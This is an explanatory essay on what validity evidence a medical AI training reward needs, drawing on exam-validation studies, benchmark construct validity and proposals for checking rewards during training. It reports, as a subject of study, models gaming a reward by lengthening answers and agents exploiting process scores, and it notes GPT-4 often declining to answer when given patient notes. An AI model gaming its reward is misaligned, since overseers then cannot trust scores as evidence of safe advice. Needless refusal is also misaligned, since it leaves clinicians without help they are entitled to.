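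Xu and colleagues also suggest how to keep a minority view when someone has to make a single decision. When judges disagree, a court still issues one binding ruling, and the dissenting judges publish their reasons beside it. A medical answer could similarly give the woman one recommended plan, the best reason for the other plan, and a plain statement of what would justify switching, such as a greater fear of bleeding or a second radiologist who sees no clot. It would not mention a vote for the clot-dissolving drug, because the doctors who reviewed the reasons would have rejected that vote as an error.

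## What validity evidence does a medical reward signal need?

A developer who has matched the reward to the cause of the disagreement still has to show that the reward works. Doctors' agreement that the criteria are sensible isn't enough, because doctors also found the patient management problems of the 1960s sensible, yet students outscored practising physicians on them.

### Validity belongs to a use

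In the modern view, validity belongs to a particular use of a test's scores, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain this with the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA is often high in men without cancer, and testing leads to needless biopsies and finds cancers that treatment often doesn't help. But it is still useful for monitoring men who have already been diagnosed with prostate cancer and treated.

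A rubric score can likewise be good enough to compare ten models in a research paper but a poor reward for training one of them. Calling the score "validated" doesn't show that it suits either use, because the word means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been weak, unfavourable or from a different use. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, for example, concludes that its evidence justifies using a surgical-robot checklist to give trainees feedback but not yet to accredit them.

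Cook and Hatala treat validity as a hypothesis. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down the intended decision and every assumption behind it, then tests the most doubtful assumptions first. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten (2011), in *General overview of the theories used in assessment*, add that a study supports validity only if it had a good chance of contradicting it. If a model grader agrees with doctors about answers that are obviously good or obviously terrible, we learn very little, since almost any grader would agree with them there.

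### Kane's four inferences and Messick's five sources

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, divided the reasoning that leads from a performance to a decision into four inferences. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten illustrate them with blood pressure. A nurse turns the sounds in a stethoscope into two numbers (scoring). One reading may be high because the patient has just run upstairs, so the nurse measures again on other occasions to estimate the patient's usual pressure (generalisation). The doctor uses the usual pressure to judge the state of the heart and arteries (extrapolation), then draws a conclusion about the patient's health and decides what to do (implications). A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong decision.

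The psychologist Samuel Messick had earlier listed five sources of validity evidence, which fit into Kane's chain roughly as follows.

| Inference | What it assumes about a reward | Messick's sources of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The reward for an answer reflects how good its advice is | Content (how experts chose and weighted the criteria) and response process (how graders applied them) |
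| Generalisation | Other cases, rubric writers and graders would give a similar result | Content (how developers sampled the cases) and internal structure (reliability) |
| Extrapolation | Answers with higher rewards would also be better advice about real patients | Relationships with other variables, such as independent judgements and outcomes |
| Implications | Training on the reward does more good than harm | Consequences, intended or not |

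Messick's list doesn't map exactly onto Kane's chain. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together, belongs to internal structure in Messick's list, but Cook and Hatala place it under extrapolation in Kane's chain. They advise people who are learning Kane's framework not to match it with older ones. Messick's list is good for checking that nothing is missing, but it gives little help in deciding what to study first. Kane's chain is more useful for that, because one can look for its weakest link and start there.

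### Licensing scores and later complaints

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) made the best-known attempt to test the later links for a medical examination, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*. They followed all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination, a 20-case OSCE, between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The doctors had also taken a written examination with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 key-feature problems.

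By 2005 the doctors had been in practice for 2 to 12 years. Patients had filed 1,116 complaints against them, and the medical regulators upheld 696 after investigation. Of the doctors, 17.1% had at least one upheld complaint. The table gives the relative rate of upheld complaints for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower than others, adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training. A relative rate of 1.5 means 50% more upheld complaints.

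| Score | Reliability | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.29 (not significant) |
| Key-feature problems | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| OSCE: communication | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| OSCE: gathering information | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| OSCE: problem-solving | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The OSCE's scores for gathering information were more reliable than its scores for communication, but they did not predict complaints. Key-feature problems predicted complaints better than multiple-choice questions did, despite being less reliable. This ranking is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that key-feature problems predicted complaints because their writers chose decisions that doctors often get wrong and that can harm patients. They also propose choosing the items on the OSCE's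 information-gathering checklists this way.

Developers could draw a direct lesson about rubrics from this study, but it has limits. Complaints measure only part of what makes a good doctor, and more than half of the upheld complaints concerned communication or attitude. After adjustment, doctors in Quebec had about half the complaint rate of doctors in Ontario, which may reflect differences in how patients complain or how regulators handle complaints. More generally, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten point out that anyone who validates a test against an outcome must also ask whether the outcome is itself a valid measure, and what to validate it against.

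The complaint rate rose as key-feature scores fell from 600 to 450 (the average was about 500), but there was no systematic relationship outside that range. This is acceptable for an examination board that wants to stop weak candidates from practising. It matters more in training, because a developer who keeps raising a model's score can't assume that the next hundred points will bring as much benefit as the last hundred.

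### Newer studies of patients' outcomes

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked examination scores to patient deaths. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by older Americans, and allowed for differences between hospitals. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter of the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, this is about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days, the relative difference was 3.5%.

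The supervisors who had trained these doctors had also rated them, and those ratings were not associated with any of the outcomes. Doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% more deaths than doctors with low ratings, with a confidence interval from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), a press release from the board that runs the examination, Gray argues that a good standardised test can be more informative than evaluators' subjective judgements. Gray works for the board, so he isn't a neutral party, but the result should worry anyone who plans to train a model on doctors' general impressions of its answers. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the supervisors, who also rate qualities such as professionalism that may have little effect on deaths within a week.)

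Studies of the general American licensing examination had similar results. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). An earlier analysis of the same data had found 5.5%, so the 2025 study is a check on the statistics rather than an independent replication. It was conducted by researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which maintains the examination's data.

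Abulela and colleagues also estimated that differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Even a large improvement in a doctor's reasoning will therefore have a small effect on deaths. A simple randomised trial would need about 65,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% relative reduction in a death rate of 3.5%.

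All of these studies are observational, so better scores may be correlated with other advantages. But together the studies are much stronger evidence than most medical AI benchmarks have.

### Exam questions and hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should validate a benchmark before using it to judge models. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability its users claim it does. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% relied on benchmarks made from medical examinations, most often MedQA, a set of American licensing questions.

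One study tested MedQA by taking the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, and finding ten hospital notes in which a doctor's plan included it. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the questions but only 28% of the matching patients, while Llama 3 was right on 54% of the questions and 48% of the patients. When GPT-4 answered a question correctly, it was right about 29% of the matching patients, so a correct answer hardly helped to predict its accuracy on them.

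Across the seven models that Alaa and colleagues report, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy is about −0.06. They describe it as modest, but it is close to zero, and seven models are too few to estimate it well. They also say that GPT-4 came first on MedQA, but in their table a smaller model, PMY MedLlama, scored higher, with 75%.

The models are now old, and the matching was crude because two patients may both take an anticoagulant for reasons unrelated to the exam question. GPT-4 also often declined to answer when given the notes, which is a different failure from not knowing the medicine. The notes show what a doctor decided, but other plans may have been just as defensible. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing that researchers can test a benchmark this way than for measuring how bad MedQA is.

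### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks can also fail because of the cases they contain. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 questions from the public in six health benchmarks, including HealthBench. Two physicians checked a sample of the labels and found 97% reasonable.

Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Preventive care made up 2.7% of the questions and 23% of the visits. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Only 4.6% were explicitly about someone over 65. Seventy-three questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, but only 9 of them came from the newest benchmarks, which include conversations with chatbots.

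Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that visits to a doctor may be the wrong standard, because people ask chatbots about different things. They also don't show that models do worse on the neglected topics, only that the benchmarks can't be used to check. Gaps in a training reward affect what the model learns. If few training cases involve older patients with several diseases, the model gets little correction when it advises them badly, and much more practice at answering simple questions from healthy adults.

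### Should a reward cover the process?

Some medical AI systems now work as agents that gather information, order tests and act on the results over many steps. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2026) argues that scoring only an agent's final answer is not enough. An agent might reach the right diagnosis for abdominal pain after a series of needless scans. The paper proposes judging whether each action was sensible at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications, and whether it wasted tests or money. Panels of doctors would define an acceptable range of practice instead of one correct path.

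Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report that human experts solve the same case in very different ways, and that questions about a candidate's process predict competence less well than the results do. Rewarding an agent for following an expert's steps could therefore repeat the mistake of the patient management problems. The acceptable range and penalising only dangerous or clearly wasteful steps would both help. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't test their proposal. They warn that agents could learn to exploit such scores, and they expect good benchmarks of this kind to be expensive to build.

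### A validity argument for training a model to advise on management

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to advise hospital doctors on managing adult patients, and the doctors make the final decisions. The reward will come from rubrics and a model grader. Each of Kane's inferences then becomes a claim the developer can test. The studies and thresholds below are proposals, and no one has yet carried out the full set of studies for a medical reward.

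The **scoring** claim is that the reward rises and falls with the quality of the advice. It requires evidence that the criteria are medically right and that the grader applies them correctly, including to answers that recommend different defensible plans. Doctors who did not write the rubrics could provide this evidence by writing a good, focused answer to each of 100 cases, then three variations of each answer. One variation recommends another defensible plan and argues for it equally well, one adds a dangerous drug, and one adds six tests that the patient doesn't need. The reward should stay about the same for the other plan, fall sharply for the dangerous drug, and not rise for the extra tests.

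The claim fails if extra tests raise the reward in more than a handful of cases, or if one defensible plan regularly scores higher than another. The invented rubric that gave 18/18 to a list of every option for the 78-year-old woman would not pass this study. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* sets a similar standard, in which an answer that differs from the reference is not automatically an error but must still be safe, suited to the patient and grounded in evidence.

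The **generalisation** claim is that another competent team, using other cases and another grader, would have rewarded the same kinds of answers. To support it, the developer needs to measure how much the reward varies with the team, the cases and the grader. For example, two teams of doctors could separately write rubrics for the same 200 cases, and two graders from different companies could apply both sets to the same answers. If the two teams' rubrics disagree about which of two answers is better almost as often as they agree, the reward depends mainly on which team wrote the rubrics.

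The developer should also report the results separately for groups such as pregnant women, people with kidney disease and patients over 75, because good average agreement could hide poor agreement about the patients for whom mistakes are most dangerous.

**Extrapolation.** Rubric cases are usually short and tidy, whereas hospital records are long and full of irrelevant detail. The developer needs evidence that answers with higher rewards would also be better advice for the patients in those records. To get it, the developer could take several hundred recent records, cut each one off just before an important decision, and ask the model for advice before and after training. Specialists who have never seen the rubrics would compare the two answers without knowing which was which. They would also note any dangerous recommendation, such as a drug listed among the patient's allergies.

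If the reward has risen a lot but the specialists prefer the original model's advice, or see no difference, the claim fails. Something similar has happened with language-model judges, which preferred an untrained model's answers once they no longer had the rubric. Patients' outcomes can't replace the specialists' judgments, because a patient's record shows the result of only the plan that was followed.

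**Implications.** A reward is used to change a model, not to make a decision about a candidate as an examination is. The last claim is that this change does more good than harm once doctors use the model. Unlike a medical school, which can't train the same student twice, a developer can train the same model several times under different conditions. It could train several copies with the reward and several with a cheaper alternative, then randomly assign doctors to work through simulated cases with advice from one kind of model, the other kind, or no model. The study would record the doctors' final decisions, the tests they ordered and the dangers they missed.

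The claim fails if doctors who use the trained model order more tests without choosing better treatments, or make more dangerous decisions for any large group of patients. It could fail even if the model's answers improve, for instance because doctors are less likely to check long, confident advice.

Most published evidence on medical rewards concerns agreement between graders and doctors, which bears on scoring and generalisation. Much less evidence supports extrapolation and implications, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on testing those two.

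### Retesting the reward during training

A higher reward must keep indicating better advice while a model is being trained to raise it. Examinations rarely face this requirement in the same form. Some students learn tricks, but a candidate takes a licensing examination only once or a few times and doesn't find out the mark for each sentence. In contrast, one pass through the medical prompts in the experiment on weak and strong graders would produce about 200,000 scored answers.

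A simple model shows how the meaning can change even if nobody touches the rubric. Suppose the reward for an answer is the sum of its quality and an irrelevant bonus for length, and that the two vary independently. The correlation between reward and quality is then:

√[variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of bonus)]

Before training, some answers are good and others are poor, so quality might have a variance of 4 and the length bonus a variance of 1. The correlation between reward and quality is then √(4/5), or 0.89. After some training, nearly all the answers include the important points, and the variance of quality falls to 0.25. The correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45, and further training can raise the reward mostly by making answers longer. If longer answers are also worse, the correlation can become negative.

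Validity evidence gathered before training therefore soon goes out of date. The developer should repeat the main checks at intervals with fresh answers from the current model, because a stored set of old answers won't contain the tricks the model has learned since. The grader for these checks should come from a different company and not be used in training, and doctors who didn't write the training rubrics should write some of the rubrics for the checks. Doctors should also compare the current model's answers with earlier ones without using a rubric, since a second grader with the same rubric will miss the rubric's faults.

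If doctors truly prefer one model 60% to 40%, about 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it. At ten minutes each, that is 33 hours of doctors' time per check. The developer should decide before training begins what result would stop it, such as the reward rising while doctors prefer the earlier model. Repeatedly consulting the same doctors or grader to choose the best version is also a weak form of optimisation, so a final set of cases should stay unused until the end.

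Patient outcomes provide a more independent check, but they can't guide individual training steps. They become useful once doctors start using a version of the model. If its advice leads to more bleeds or readmissions than expected from its reward scores, the developer should correct the reward before using it to train the next version.

### Three uses with different standards

A research benchmark, a training reward and a decision to deploy don't need the same evidence, even when all three use the same rubrics.

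| Use | What the score decides | Evidence that would be enough | Evidence it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmark | Which models did better on a defined set of tasks | Sound scoring, enough cases, and a clear account of which patients and tasks it covers | Patient outcomes, if its authors don't claim that it predicts them |
| Training reward | Which answers become more likely | Correct ranking of answers to the same question, and repeated independent checks during training | A pass mark, or scores that are comparable between questions |
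| Deployment | Whether doctors use a particular model with patients | Studies of that model in the hands of its users, then prospective evidence from patients | Proof that the training reward was valid |

The last entry is included because a good reward can still produce a bad model if something else in training goes wrong, and a mediocre reward can produce a useful one. A hospital therefore needs evidence about the model itself. A valid reward makes success more likely and could justify a smaller first trial, but it doesn't replace the trial.

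A training reward also needs less evidence than deployment does in one respect, because if the reward turns out to be faulty, the developer can discard the model before any patient is affected. This holds only if the later tests are independent of the reward. A developer who trains a model on rubrics, tests it with the same kind of rubrics and then releases it has in effect based the deployment decision on a research benchmark.

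The standard for deployment should also depend on what the model is allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy (2025)* sorts medical systems into levels from 0 (general information) to 3 (agents that prepare actions for a person to review), with advice on managing a particular patient at level 2. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it, so a level 3 agent needs evidence that its advice is good and that it uses its tools safely.

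Little of the current evidence comes from deployed systems. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that leading models match or beat clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but mainly in simulated cases, which doesn't establish that they are safe or effective in real care. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found relatively little prospective research on agents in routine practice.

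### Is this too slow and expensive?

Tamblyn and colleagues waited up to 12 years for their results. Developers release new models every few months, so a model may be obsolete by the time a study of its effect on patients ends. Medical knowledge also changes, and results from one of the current trials could make a rubric for small lung clots wrong.

Educational researchers faced a version of this objection long before language models. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* observes that Messick seemed to require every kind of evidence for every test, which would take a "monumental effort". Kane's approach is more practical because it lets users concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions and require less evidence when little is at stake. A developer who already has good evidence that a grader applies criteria correctly doesn't need to keep collecting more of it.

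The checks during training would take about 167 hours for five rounds of 200 comparisons, roughly a quarter of the time that physicians spent editing the *ClinAlign* rubrics. Even at $200 an hour, they would cost about $33,000, which is a serious expense for a university group but a small one for a company that trains large models.

Developers can also reuse some of this work for later models. They can keep the cases, rubrics and sets of deliberately altered answers, and replace only those that new research has made wrong. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results, which would share the cost without sharing patients' data. But developers have to test how a reward behaves under training again for each new model, because it may exploit weaknesses that the last one missed.

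The objection is strongest for patient outcomes. No developer could run a trial with 130,000 patients for every new version, and even that trial would be too small to detect many rare harms. Faster measures, such as prescribing errors that a pharmacist catches, would need fewer patients, but someone would have to show that improving them helps patients. A hospital could introduce a new version gradually, compare it with the previous one on randomly chosen wards, and withdraw it if errors rise. Until such evidence exists, a developer can use the reward for research and training, but shouldn't cite a high score as proof that the model's advice is safe.
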